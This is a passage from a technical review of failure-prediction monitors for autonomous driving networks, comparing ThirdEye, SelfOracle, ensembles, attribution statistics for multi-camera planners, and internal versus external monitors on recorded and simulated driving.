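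An invented example with four regions shows how the first two scores work.

| Region | Previous frame | Current frame |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane marking | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Right lane marking | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Trees | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Sky | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The average score is 0.5 and the change score is 0.1. The change score is small because the decreases on the lane markings cancel most of the increases on the trees and sky. If the highlighting had moved from the road to the trees without becoming brighter overall, the formula would give zero. Ignoring the signs of the differences would give 0.5, which describes the change much better. The printed formula keeps the signs, but ThirdEye's software may ignore them, since all the scores are positive according to the paper.

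Stocco and colleagues expected maps to be more scattered and less intense during bad driving, which suggests a lower average score, but ThirdEye raises an alarm when the average is unusually high. The average can rise if the highlighting spreads over enough of the image, as in the example, but it can also rise if the network responds more strongly to the lane markings alone. So a successful alarm doesn't confirm that the network was relying on the wrong parts of the image.

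ThirdEye divides the drive into one-second windows and takes either the highest or the mean score in each, to reduce the effect of single odd frames. Like SelfOracle, it sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from normal driving, so about 5% of normal windows should raise an alarm.

### The first results

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on 71 laps in the Udacity driving simulator, during which the car left the track 349 times. The laps formed three benchmarks:

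- **Extreme conditions:** 21 laps in darkness, rain, snow or fog, or in darkness combined with one of the others.
- **Moderate conditions:** 30 laps in rain, snow or fog, at ten intensities each, without the large changes in light.
- **Faulty models:** 20 laps in sunshine by damaged versions of DAVE-2, which had faults such as wrongly labelled training data or a badly chosen learning rate.

The researchers checked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before each failure. The car drove at a constant 30 mph, and earlier work in the same simulator had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at that speed.

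They combined recall and precision into a score called F3:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. F3 gives recall much more weight, on the reasoning that a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. For example, ThirdEye had a precision of 69% and a recall of 100% on the faulty models, so F3 was (10 × 0.69 × 1) / (9 × 0.69 + 1) = 0.96, or 96 on the percentage scale the paper uses. If precision had been 100% and recall 69%, F3 would have been only 71.

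The results below are averages over the three warning times. They use the highest score in each window and, for ThirdEye, the change between frames.

| Benchmark | ThirdEye recall | ThirdEye precision | ThirdEye F3 | SelfOracle recall | SelfOracle precision | SelfOracle F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | 100% | 30% | 80 | 87% | 23% | 33 |
| Moderate conditions | 96% | 34% | 80 | 98% | 23% | 69 |
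| Faulty models | 100% | 69% | 96 | 74% | 48% | 69 |
| All | 99% | 44% | 85 | 86% | 31% | 57 |

The version based on reconstruction error also averaged an F3 of 85, and the simple average of the map reached 83. Using the mean of each window instead of its highest value made a much bigger difference than the choice of score, reducing F3 for the change score from 85 to 61.

SelfOracle's F3 score in extreme conditions appears to be wrong. A precision of 23% and a recall of 87% give an F3 of 68, not 33. Averaging over several drives could explain a difference of a few points, but hardly one of 35. The paper's claim that ThirdEye improved F3 by 142% in these conditions depends on the lower figure. With 68, the improvement would be about 18%, and SelfOracle's overall average would rise from 57 to about 69. ThirdEye's average would still be higher, but by 16 points instead of 28.

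F3 can also make a monitor with many false alarms look good. In extreme conditions, ThirdEye scored 80 with about seven false alarms for every three correct ones. If 30% of the windows preceded a failure, a monitor that raised an alarm in every window would score 81. The published results do not include false positive rates, so it is hard to tell how much better ThirdEye was than such a monitor.

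The strongest evidence for attribution came from the faulty models. In one case, a damaged network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose sharply a few seconds beforehand, whereas SelfOracle's crossed the threshold only after the car had left the track. This is consistent with the attribution map containing information about the network that the camera image lacks.

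But ThirdEye may often have detected faulty networks rather than imminent failures. Its F3 on the faulty networks was the same three seconds before a failure as one second before. Stocco and colleagues suggest that these networks were highly uncertain all the time. Because the threshold came from the undamaged network, a faulty network's scores could exceed it during much of a lap. That would be useful for testing a car before it goes on the road, but a driver needs to know which moments are dangerous.

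### The 2024 retest

Grewal and colleagues, including two of ThirdEye's creators, Tonella and Stocco, later retested it on the same three benchmarks. They compared the version of ThirdEye based on changes between frames with SelfOracle, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles.

| Benchmark | ThirdEye recall | ThirdEye precision | ThirdEye F3 | SelfOracle F3 | F3 of a five-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
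| Extreme conditions | 94% | 19% | 66 | 92 | 87 |
| Moderate conditions | 75% | 12% | 47 | 76 | 89 |
| Faulty models | 95% | 43% | 84 | 57 | 93 |
| All | 88% | 24% | 66 | 75 | 90 |

ThirdEye's average F3 was 66, compared with 85 in the first study. SelfOracle scored 75, Monte Carlo dropout scored 76 at best, and ensembles scored from 90 with five networks to 94 with fifty. ThirdEye still caught most failures, but about three in four of its alarms were false. The five-network ensemble caught more failures, 94%, and 78% of its alarms were correct.

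ThirdEye still clearly outperformed SelfOracle on faulty models, catching 91% of failures three seconds ahead, compared with SelfOracle's 41%. The five-network ensemble caught 81%, but it gave no false alarms on this benchmark, while 59% of ThirdEye's alarms were false. Lowering the ensemble's threshold might have let it catch as many failures as ThirdEye, but with some false alarms.

ThirdEye was also about 105 times slower than the ensembles, the reverse of what Stocco and colleagues had expected. In the first study, they had argued that methods based on uncertainty might be too slow for a moving car. If the comparison was with the five-network ensemble, which took 2.5 milliseconds per image, ThirdEye needed about a quarter of a second, during which the simulated car would travel about 3.5 metres.

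The delay could also reduce accuracy. The researchers tested ThirdEye's accuracy on maps they had computed in advance, but at that speed it could process only about four images per second. With fewer maps in each window, it might miss a brief spike.

A better implementation would probably be faster. The researchers ran everything on an ordinary processor, whereas Nishankar and colleagues ran SmoothGrad on a graphics card in 21 milliseconds for a small photograph. ThirdEye runs 20 noisy copies of the image forwards and backwards through the network, while a five-network ensemble needs five forward runs. That is many times more work, but it doesn't obviously explain a factor of 105.

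### Why the ranking changed

Grewal and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell exactly how much each one mattered. They attribute the new scores for ThirdEye and SelfOracle to how they measured time. The first study treated every 15 frames as one second, but the laps came from computers running at different frame rates. At 30 frames per second, for example, 15 frames cover only half a second, so a warning counted as three seconds ahead could really come much closer to the failure. The retest used the actual frame rate of each lap.

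If a monitor uses the highest score in a window, a longer window is also more likely to raise an alarm. Suppose each frame has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of an alarm is then 14% for a window of 15 frames and 26% for one of 30. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real effect would be smaller, but it could still change both recall and precision.

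This explanation fits some results better than others. In their discussion, Grewal and colleagues mention the correction only for extreme conditions, although they say elsewhere that they applied it to every benchmark. ThirdEye's F3 fell by 14 points in extreme conditions but by 33 in moderate ones. If the correction mainly affected the extreme laps, something else must have caused much of the decline.

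In the retest, the researchers also chose the best threshold for each method. SelfOracle's threshold moved from the 95th to the 99th percentile of normal scores, and its precision in extreme conditions rose from 23% to 72%. ThirdEye did best at its original threshold, the 95th percentile, so the tuning helped SelfOracle but cannot have lowered ThirdEye's score. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same laps they reported results on, so all the methods may look somewhat better than they would on new drives.

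Finally, the retest included 265 failures instead of 349. Removing some failures could have changed the results, especially if ThirdEye had detected nearly all of them.

If SelfOracle's original average should have been about 69, it improved by only six points in the retest. ThirdEye declined by 19 points. The reversal would then have come mainly from ThirdEye doing worse, which would make the frame rates and the choice of failures more important than the new thresholds.

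The comparison with ensembles is also complicated because ThirdEye used the original steering networks, while the researchers had to train new copies of DAVE-2 for the ensembles and kept only those that could drive several laps without a mistake. On the faulty-model benchmark, these healthy networks apparently processed images from cars driven by damaged networks. Their disagreement could show that a car was in an unusual position on the road, but it did not measure the damaged network's own uncertainty. In a real car, copies trained on the same wrongly labelled data might all agree. ThirdEye could have an advantage in that case, but neither study tested it.

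### What the two studies leave open

Both studies used one small steering network, DAVE-2, and one simulator. The only failure in either study was leaving the track, and neither tested collisions with other vehicles or pedestrians. DAVE-2 outputs a single steering angle, so it is easy to choose which output the attribution map should explain. Stocco and colleagues warn that other attribution methods might give different results from SmoothGrad.

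The number of failures makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the first study, about two-thirds of the 349 failures came from 20 laps by faulty models, an average of more than 11 per lap. These failures were not independent tests, because a damaged network that drifts off at one bend may well drift off at the next for the same reason. If ThirdEye had detected all 230 of 230 independent failures, one could be 95% confident that its true recall was at least 98.7%. If each lap counts as one test, detecting all 20 supports a recall of only at least 86% at the same confidence level.

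The researchers also created the faults deliberately, and discarded damaged networks that failed all the time. Discarding them was reasonable, because a car that leaves the road immediately doesn't need a monitor. But a network that passes a company's normal tests would probably have subtler faults than one that leaves the track 11 times in a lap, and its maps might look normal for nearly the whole drive.

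Weather changes the camera image, and the attribution map depends on the image as well as the network, so ThirdEye's scores could rise in snow partly because the images look different. The most useful missing test would be to compute the same average and frame-to-frame change directly from the camera images and compare how well the two sets of scores predict failures. This would be simple to run, and Mohseni and colleagues did something similar when they trained their predictor on both images and maps. If the image scores predicted failures equally well, the attribution maps would be adding little.

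No replication of ThirdEye on another simulator or a real car appears to have been published by late 2026, and later studies have often used SelfOracle for comparison instead. Stocco and d'Amorim, who helped create ThirdEye, worked with Naziri to test two larger driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, in the CARLA simulator, which has city streets with traffic and pedestrians. Both systems combine camera and lidar data. The researchers compared their collision forecasts with SelfOracle and random selection, but not with ThirdEye. *EvoEye* (2026) presents a monitor for complete driving systems and compares it with SelfOracle, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and time to collision, a measure of how soon two vehicles would meet if they kept moving as they are. None of those baselines uses attribution maps.

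## Can attributions predict the errors of planners that use several cameras?

The lane-keeping networks in these tests turned one camera image into one steering angle. Both the explanation and the error are harder to define for a planner that turns images from six cameras into a whole path. Yang and colleagues addressed both problems in May 2026. They computed attribution maps for three such planners, reduced each set of maps to three numbers, and tested whether the numbers could predict errors in the planned path. They chose maps because a scene's danger does not indicate whether the planner will handle it well.

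### Searching six images at once

The method cuts the six images into small regions of similar colour and puts all the regions into one pool. To find out which ones a plan depends on, it hides some of them behind filler and reruns the planner. If y is the path planned from the full images, a set of regions S gets two scores:

keep(S) = −(distance between y and the path planned from S alone)

remove(S) = distance between y and the path planned without S

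The method adds the two scores, with a weight on each, and looks for sets with a high total. Using both scores helps with overlapping cameras. Suppose a cyclist appears at the edge of the front image and again in the front-right image. The planner needs to see the cyclist only once, and hiding both views moves the path by 4 metres. With equal weights, the scores are:

| Regions in S | Keep score | Remove score | Total |
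|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Cyclist in one image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist in both images | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Each view raises the total by 4, so they get equal credit. The keep score alone would give all the credit to whichever view the search added first, and the remove score alone would give it all to the other.

The search is greedy. It tries every remaining region, adds the one that raises the total most, and repeats. Each region's attribution score is the amount by which it raised the total. With 60 regions, the search tries 60 sets, then 59, and so on, or 1,830 in all, and each set requires two runs of the planner. Yang and colleagues save time by grouping neighbouring regions, ranking the groups, and then ranking the regions inside each group. With ten groups of six regions, the search tries only 55 + 10 × 21 = 265 sets. But a region in a low-ranked group can never rank above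 one in a higher-ranked group, however important it is.

The researchers compared their search with RISE, which hides regions at random, and with EAGLE, which searches greedily without the groups. They ran insertion and deletion tests on 1,000 samples, measuring how closely each path matched the original. The table gives the range over the three planners.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
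|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.59 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.42 | 203 to 1,539 |
| Grouped search | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.11 to 0.21 | 174 to 1,270 |
| EAGLE | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.08 to 0.15 | 658 to 6,361 |

The grouped search came fairly close to EAGLE in about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Its lead over RISE is less impressive than it looks because the search, unlike RISE, optimises the keep and remove scores, which are nearly the same measurements as the insertion and deletion tests.

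### Three numbers from each set of maps

To compare maps from different scenes, the researchers take the absolute values of the scores and divide each by their sum, so that each pixel in the six images has a share p of the attribution. A region that lowered the total therefore counts as much as one that raised it by the same amount. They then compute three statistics.

Attribution entropy measures how evenly the attribution covers all the pixels:

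H = −Σ p log p

For an image with only four pixels, equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17.

The spread within a camera is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre in each image, with more weight on cameras that have more attribution. Two equally strong spots 600 pixels apart in one image are each 300 pixels from their centre, so the spread is 90,000. If the spots are 40 pixels apart, the spread is 400. Both maps have the same entropy, because entropy does not depend on position.

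The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, shows how unevenly the attribution falls across the cameras:

Gini = (sum of |m − m′| over all ordered pairs of cameras) / (2 × 6 × total)

Here m and m′ are the two cameras' amounts of attribution. If each of the six cameras has a sixth of the total, every difference is zero and so is the coefficient. If the front camera has 0.75 of the total and the other five have 0.05 each, the front camera differs from each of the others by 0.70. Counting each pair in both orders gives 10 × 0.70 = 7, so the coefficient is 7/12, or about 0.58. The highest possible value with six cameras is 0.83, when one camera has all the attribution.

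Yang and colleagues expected low entropy, low spread and a high Gini coefficient to accompany errors, because a plan based on one small area or one camera could change sharply if something blocked the view. That seems plausible, but heavy reliance on one camera is often normal. On a straight, empty road, for example, a planner has good reason to rely mainly on the front camera.

### How well the numbers predicted errors

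The researchers tested three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, with their published weights on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The test was open-loop, so none of the planners controlled a car. The researchers measured error by ADE, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. They also counted a collision whenever the planned path overlapped the recorded position of any obstacle.

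For each planner, they fitted one formula to predict ADE from the three statistics and another to predict collisions. They judged the ADE formula by its Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual errors rank the samples in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They also fitted the formulas on 80% of the scenes and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for 20 random splits.

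| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ADE, all scenes | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Correlation with ADE, held-out scenes | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Collision AUROC, all scenes | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Collision AUROC, held-out scenes | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Collision AUROC with RISE maps, all scenes | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The predicted ranking has a real but modest correlation of 0.30 with the actual ranking, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. The held-out results are reassuring, since a formula with three inputs has little capacity to overfit to individual scenes, but the held-out scenes came from the same dataset as the others.

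The maps were better at identifying very large errors than moderately large ones. On all scenes, the AUROC for picking out the worst tenth of samples by ADE was 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.68 to 0.69 for the worst 30%. Flagging the most suspicious tenth of the held-out samples caught 40% to 42% of the worst tenth, four times as many as random flagging would catch. In 1,000 samples, this would give about 40 correct alarms, 60 false alarms and 60 missed errors. Flagging a fifth of the samples caught 61% to 64% of the worst tenth, but only 31% to 32% of the alarms were correct.

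A good score should be most reliable for the samples it ranks as most suspicious, but on BridgeAD it was less reliable for the top 5% than for the next 5%. Only 34% of the top 5% were among the worst tenth of samples, which implies that about half of the next 5% were. This difference could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the 34% was 26 percentage points.

Most collision alarms could still be false at an AUROC of 0.77. As a rough guide, suppose that 1% of planned paths collide and that the scores of safe and colliding paths follow bell curves of equal width. With a false positive rate of 5%, the monitor would catch about 27% of the collisions, and about 5% of its alarms would be correct. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the AUROC as a safety certificate.

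RISE maps gave a weaker signal, which the researchers link to the maps' lower faithfulness. If they are right, EAGLE's maps should predict errors better than those of the grouped search, but the risk tests did not include EAGLE. With only two methods tested, it is hard to know whether faithfulness or some other difference between the maps explains the weaker signal. On GenAD, the RISE result, with a margin of 0.11, was also too uncertain to distinguish from the main one.

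### Is concentration or scatter the danger sign?

The three planners had similar totals, but their best predictors differed. Entropy was the best single predictor of collisions on BridgeAD and UniAD, with AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.69. On GenAD, the spread within a camera was best, at 0.72, and entropy had almost no correlation with ADE (0.04). With RISE maps, the Gini coefficient was the best predictor on GenAD. A company therefore couldn't reuse a formula fitted to one planner on another. It would need a new set of labelled errors for each planner, and probably after each major update.

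The direction of the effect is even less clear. ThirdEye's designers expected scattered maps before a failure, whereas Yang and colleagues expected concentrated ones. Their published tables show how strongly entropy is related to error, but not whether low or high entropy is the warning sign, because they flip the sign of each result so that a positive number always means higher risk. The paper's discussion of its uses also lists "spatially diffuse" reliance among the patterns that may accompany risk, although its hypothesis was that a low spread is dangerous.

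Concentrated attention is a design goal in several newer systems. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (Que, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that reads the cameras through 32 learned queries instead of building a full overhead view of the scene. Its average error on nuScenes was 0.296 metres, against 0.302 for a version with the overhead view, and it had about half as many parameters. In the eight samples the researchers inspected, one group of queries concentrated its attention on a few patches of the rear-camera images, a pattern that an alarm for concentrated attention might well flag.

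Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) restrict the evidence even more deliberately in *GGDriver*. For each candidate path, their planner marks a corridor around the path in the camera images and uses the image features inside it to refine and score that path. Adding this step improved the planning scores of three planners.

*TuringPAI* (2026) uses integrated gradients over seven cameras to compare two versions of a driving model. The more efficient version tended to put more attribution on key objects and less on the sky, buildings and vegetation, which the paper presents as a sign that this version kept the important evidence. In *Beyond the Beep* (2026), the oldest version of a model that anticipates collisions in dashcam video had the most scattered attention maps.

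These examples do not refute the hypothesis, because they compare different models, while Yang and colleagues compare different moments in one model's driving. A sudden drop in the number of regions a planner uses may be a sign that it is unsafe, even though a planner designed to use only a few may be safe. Some of the examples also use attention weights, which are not attribution scores.

Both hypotheses could be right. A map may be a bad sign both when it is much narrower than usual, because the planner has missed something, and when it is much broader, because the planner has found nothing useful. The formulas in the study give each statistic a single weight, so they can treat either low or high entropy as risky, but not both. The researchers could test this with the maps they already have by measuring how far each statistic lies from its usual value in either direction.

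### What simpler information could predict

A crowded junction might cause both unusual attribution maps and large errors, in which case a monitor could count objects instead of using the maps. To check this, Yang and colleagues tried to predict errors from the number of visible objects, their spread within each image and their distribution across the cameras. Together, these gave collision AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.64.

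The researchers then tried ten more measurements, including the car's own speed, the number of objects within five metres and the number of approaching vehicles.

| | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with ADE** | | | |
| Ten scene measurements | 0.071 | 0.405 | 0.025 |
| Attribution statistics | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| Both together | 0.332 | 0.478 | 0.309 |
| **Collision AUROC** | | | |
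| Ten scene measurements | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
| Attribution statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Both together | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.772 |

On UniAD, the scene measurements predicted ADE better than the maps did. Nearly all of their predictive power came from the car's speed, which alone had a correlation of 0.399 with ADE. Adding the maps raised the correlation to 0.478, but measuring speed takes much less computation than running the planner hundreds of times.

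UniAD's errors therefore depend partly on the ego state, which attribution maps of the camera images leave out. The nuScenes dataset may make this worse. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that its scenes are relatively simple, which leads planners to make little use of perception. If a planner mostly extends the car's current motion, attribution maps describe only the smaller part of its decision that depends on images.

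The comparison on GenAD is weak evidence. Its ten-measurement formula had a collision AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, although speed alone reached 0.648. The formula could have used speed and ignored the other nine measurements, so it should have done about as well as speed alone. The fitting probably went wrong, perhaps because some samples lacked measurements or because a few extreme values distorted the weights. The ADE formulas for BridgeAD and GenAD have the same problem. On BridgeAD, the average number of radar points per object had a correlation of 0.155 by itself, more than twice that of all ten measurements together.

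The ten measurements also replaced the original three instead of being added to them. On GenAD, the number of visible objects had an AUROC of 0.624 and a correlation with ADE of 0.223, so a combined set would have been a harder test. Still, the maps predicted collisions better than any individual scene measurement on all three planners, and this comparison does not depend on how well the researchers fitted the larger formula.

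A more serious omission is the planned path. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out its length, curvature and sideways movement, arguing that these are close substitutes for the errors they wanted to predict. This makes sense for testing whether maps merely reflect the layout of the scene, but less sense for a monitor, which can measure the planned path without extra planner runs.

In turns, a planned path is harder to match to a human driver's than on a straight road, and the planner's attributions may concentrate on the road the car is entering. Entropy would then fall as errors rose, even if the concentration had nothing to do with the errors, and the curvature of the path would give the same warning immediately. On another planner, VAD, a monitor in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* reached an AUROC of 0.924 for large ADE using only the ego state, the driving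 command and the planned path. That figure is not directly comparable with those for BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, but it shows how well the missing baseline could perform.

### Relying on the wrong object

The three statistics describe how attribution is distributed across a map, but they don't identify the objects that receive it. Suppose a planner's path depends heavily on the car ahead and hardly at all on a billboard that covers an area of the same size in the front image. If the planner's reliance on the two were swapped, the entropy and the Gini coefficient would stay the same. The spread might change slightly because of the new position, but none of the statistics would identify the billboard as a bad reason to brake.

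Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, look for this kind of mistake directly. Their program removes one object at a time from the planner's internal list and measures how far the path moves. It also estimates from geometry whether the object could matter, using its class, its time to collision and whether it is on or near the car's route. In simplified form, the score for an object is

suspicion = influence × (1 − physical relevance)

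Suppose the car ahead and a parked trailer beside the road both have the highest possible influence, 1, so influence alone does not distinguish them. If the car's relevance is 0.9 and the trailer's is 0, the car scores 0.1 and the trailer scores 1. The full method also sets the score to zero for any object whose relevance is high enough, so it would never flag the car.

The method scored 0.92 on F1, which weights precision and recall equally, on an artificial benchmark where the researchers knew which objects should matter. The next-best method that needs no training scored 0.50. The researchers also applied the method to SparseDrive, a planner trained on nuScenes. Relevant objects moved the planner's path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average, but in some frames an irrelevant object moved it as much as a relevant one.

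When the researchers removed the suspicious objects, the standard open-loop scores changed by less than 0.1 metres. They conclude that displacement error cannot be used to tell whether a planner relies on the right things. This is a problem for any study that uses ADE to validate attribution maps, because a planner can produce a nearly perfect path for a bad reason, and a map that exposed that reason would count as a false alarm.

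The geometric test gets its objects from the planner's perception, so it cannot assess a pedestrian whom perception missed. It also defines relevance narrowly. A child standing still on the pavement is outside the car's route and has no time to collision, so a planner that slowed down as a precaution might get a high suspicion score. *CADET* audits what a planner relies on, and its tests do not show whether suspicious frames come before crashes.

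*What Do They See?* (2026) applies a similar idea to the camera images themselves, changing individual objects to see which ones influence the path that a vision-language-action model plans. Unlike an entropy score, these tests give an engineer a specific object to investigate.

### Could the maps be fast enough?

The grouped search took 174 seconds per sample on GenAD, 268 on BridgeAD and 1,270 on UniAD. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 3.5 kilometres before the GenAD map was ready and 25 kilometres before the UniAD one. The search would have to be roughly 350 to 2,500 times faster to produce two sets of maps per second. It is slow even for laboratory work, since processing 1,000 UniAD samples one after another would take about 15 days.

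Yang and colleagues call this their main limitation and suggest gradient methods as a possible solution. They also acknowledge that the evidence covers only three planners on recorded drives, and that reducing a map to three numbers discards most of its content. They present the method as a way for developers to find scenes worth examining before a car goes on the road, and recommend separate closed-loop tests for any practical use.

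Some gradient methods already suit newer planners. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) scores the inputs of vision-language-action models that turn random noise into actions over several steps. The method needs a single backward pass and covers the images, the written instruction and the machine's own state, so a version for cars could show whether a planner relies on the car's speed. But the paper tests it on simulated robot arms, and only as an explanation, not as a warning of errors. *TuringPAI* uses integrated gradients to explain a planned driving path, but only to compare its models visually.

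Another way to save time is to train a small network to estimate the attributions. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, did this for six driving rules instead of image regions. Each rule has a penalty that grows the more badly the planned path breaks the rule. The gradient of the penalty measures how much it would change if the path changed slightly. Computing the gradients took 62.5 milliseconds, while the small network estimated them in 8.2 milliseconds.

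The collision rule shows what such a score contains. It requires a gap of

0.5 + 0.8c + c²/8 metres

to another vehicle, where c is the speed at which the two are closing, in metres per second. At 4 metres per second, the gap must be 5.7 metres, so a planned gap of 4.7 metres falls short by one metre. The cost grows roughly with the square of the shortfall, so its gradient grows with the shortfall too. The attribution is therefore close to a direct check of the planned path against the rule.

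Ye and colleagues tested these scores in closed-loop simulation, which Yang and colleagues did not do with their maps. The estimated collision score had an average correlation of 0.16 with the collision risk over the next two seconds, compared with about zero when Ye and colleagues shuffled the frames. The exact gradients had a correlation of 0.23, so the small network lost part of an already weak signal.

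By late 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether fast attribution maps of camera images can predict a planner's failures in closed-loop driving. Three of the researchers behind the grouped search have since worked on a different kind of monitor. In Liang, Lou and colleagues' *SRP* (2026), a small program reads the planner's latent representation directly, in 1.9 milliseconds on UniAD. *SRP* compares this monitor with three others, none of which uses attribution maps.

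## Does looking inside the model tell a monitor more than the model's outputs do?

Attribution methods need access to the inside of a network or many extra runs of it. A planned path needs no extra computation, because the planner has to produce it anyway, and the car's computer already has the ego state and the driving command, such as "turn left". If a monitor can predict failures just as well from this external information, internal access isn't worth the added effort. Several groups have studied the question using the planner's latent representation, which is internal but takes less computation to obtain than attribution maps.

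### Predicting failures and adding information

Suppose a planner fails 100 times. A monitor with external information catches 80 of the failures, and a monitor with internal information catches 75. If all 75 are among the 80, the internal monitor adds nothing. If it instead catches 15 of the 20 failures that the external monitor misses, the two together catch 95. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether internal access adds anything to external information.

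Researchers can measure what internal information adds by training one monitor on external information and another on both, then comparing them on the same driving. Many results show only that internal information predicts failure by itself. For example, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports that a robot-control model's latent representation predicted failed attempts better than always guessing the more common outcome, but the robot's movements might have predicted them just as well.

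### The audit of VAD

Advani and colleagues measured how much a monitor gains from looking inside the planner VAD, using recorded driving from nuScenes. Their external monitor received 24 numbers: three for the driving command, nine for the ego state and twelve for the six points of the planned path over the next three seconds. The internal monitor received 512 numbers from VAD's planning stage, and a combined monitor received all 536. Each monitor was a small neural network trained on labelled failures.

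The table shows the AUROC for six definitions of failure.

| Failure | Internal | External | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| ADE above 2 m, or a collision the human driver avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to the side of the human's path | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
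| Contact with the road boundary that the human driver avoided | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internal monitor predicted most of these failures well, but the external one was usually better. Adding the latent representation to the external information never produced an improvement distinguishable from chance.

The latent representation must contain at least as much information as the path, because VAD computes the path from these 512 numbers. But a monitor has to learn to extract the useful part from a limited number of examples, whereas the planner has already condensed it into the path's 12 numbers. The 512 extra inputs also give the monitor more chances to fit accidental patterns.

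The choice of external information changed the result. For the second definition in the table, the ego state and command gave an AUROC of 0.753, and the path and command gave 0.815. Both are below the internal monitor's 0.844, so using either one as the baseline would have made internal access look valuable. Combining the ego state, path and command gave 0.900. This makes sense because a path that covers 15 metres in three seconds is normal for a car moving at 5 metres per second but means emergency braking at 15.

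The gain from the better baseline is also large enough to matter in practice. Under the same definition, 31.4% of the plans failed. Rejecting the riskiest fifth lowered the failure rate among the rest to 20.0% with the internal monitor, 17.1% with the external monitor and 17.6% with the two combined.

### When the planned path helps define the failure

ADE compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the external monitor already has the planned path. If the plan brakes hard for no obvious reason, the human driver probably didn't, so the monitor can predict a large ADE without detecting any danger. ADE also combines steering and speed errors. Three seconds ahead, 79% of the plans were more than a metre too far forward or back, but only 32% were more than a metre to the side.

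Advani and colleagues added the last two definitions in the table to avoid this circularity. Whether a plan comes within a metre of someone depends on where other people and vehicles later went, and whether it touches the road boundary depends on a map. The external monitor had neither piece of information. It still did better than the internal monitor on boundary contact, and adding the latent representation again brought no clear gain. On clearance, the two monitors were almost equal and both were mediocre. The researchers didn't test them in combination on clearance, so the latent representation could still have added something.

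Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well at detecting them just by recognising turns. Suppose 200 of 1,000 plans are for turns and 60 of those fail, while 20 of the 800 plans for straight driving fail. A monitor that flags every turn then catches 75% of the failures and flags 15% of the safe plans. Its AUROC is 0.80, although it cannot tell which of the turn plans will fail. In the audit, a monitor that used only the driving command reached an AUROC of 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where most heading errors occurred, every monitor was close to chance.

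The same check would be useful for a monitor based on attribution maps, which may also look different in turns.

### The results for lane maps

Advani and colleagues repeated the comparison with the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet, using the same half-metre limit on lane errors as for their density detectors. The internal monitor, which used features from the cameras and the overhead view, reached an AUROC of 0.780. An external monitor reached 0.825 using 167 measurements of the predicted lanes, such as their length, their curvature and whether two of them nearly coincided. The combined monitor scored 0.811.

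Adding the internal features changed the AUROC by an estimated −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008). When the researchers trained the monitors five times from different starting points, the average change was +0.006 (interval −0.016 to +0.027). A small gain is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely with this design. Combining the two monitors' final scores gave a gain of 0.007, which could have been chance. After the researchers removed the fifth of frames that the external monitor scored as riskiest, 32.9% of the remaining frames were failures, compared with 32.8% when they used the combined scores.

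This test is circular too, because the predicted lanes help define the error, and the researchers did not try a definition that avoids the problem. They measured only predicted lanes that matched a real one, so a lane that LaneSegNet missed completely did not count as an error. Internal information might be more useful for detecting such omissions, since a missing lane leaves nothing in the output to measure.

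### A closed-loop test with the opposite result

The Structured Representation Probe (SRP), which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, did better than external monitors in closed-loop driving. They tested it on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, with DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD as the planners. The monitor had to predict failures up to two seconds ahead, where a failure was a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route.

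SRP uses the parts of the latent representation that describe nearby road users, the car itself and the road. It gives each element a risk score ℓ with a simple linear formula and combines the N scores as follows:

risk = log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓ)]

If nine elements score 0 and one scores 5, their average is 0.5, but this formula gives 2.8, so one dangerous vehicle still has a large effect in a crowded scene. Computing the risk score added at most 2.7% to the planner's running time.

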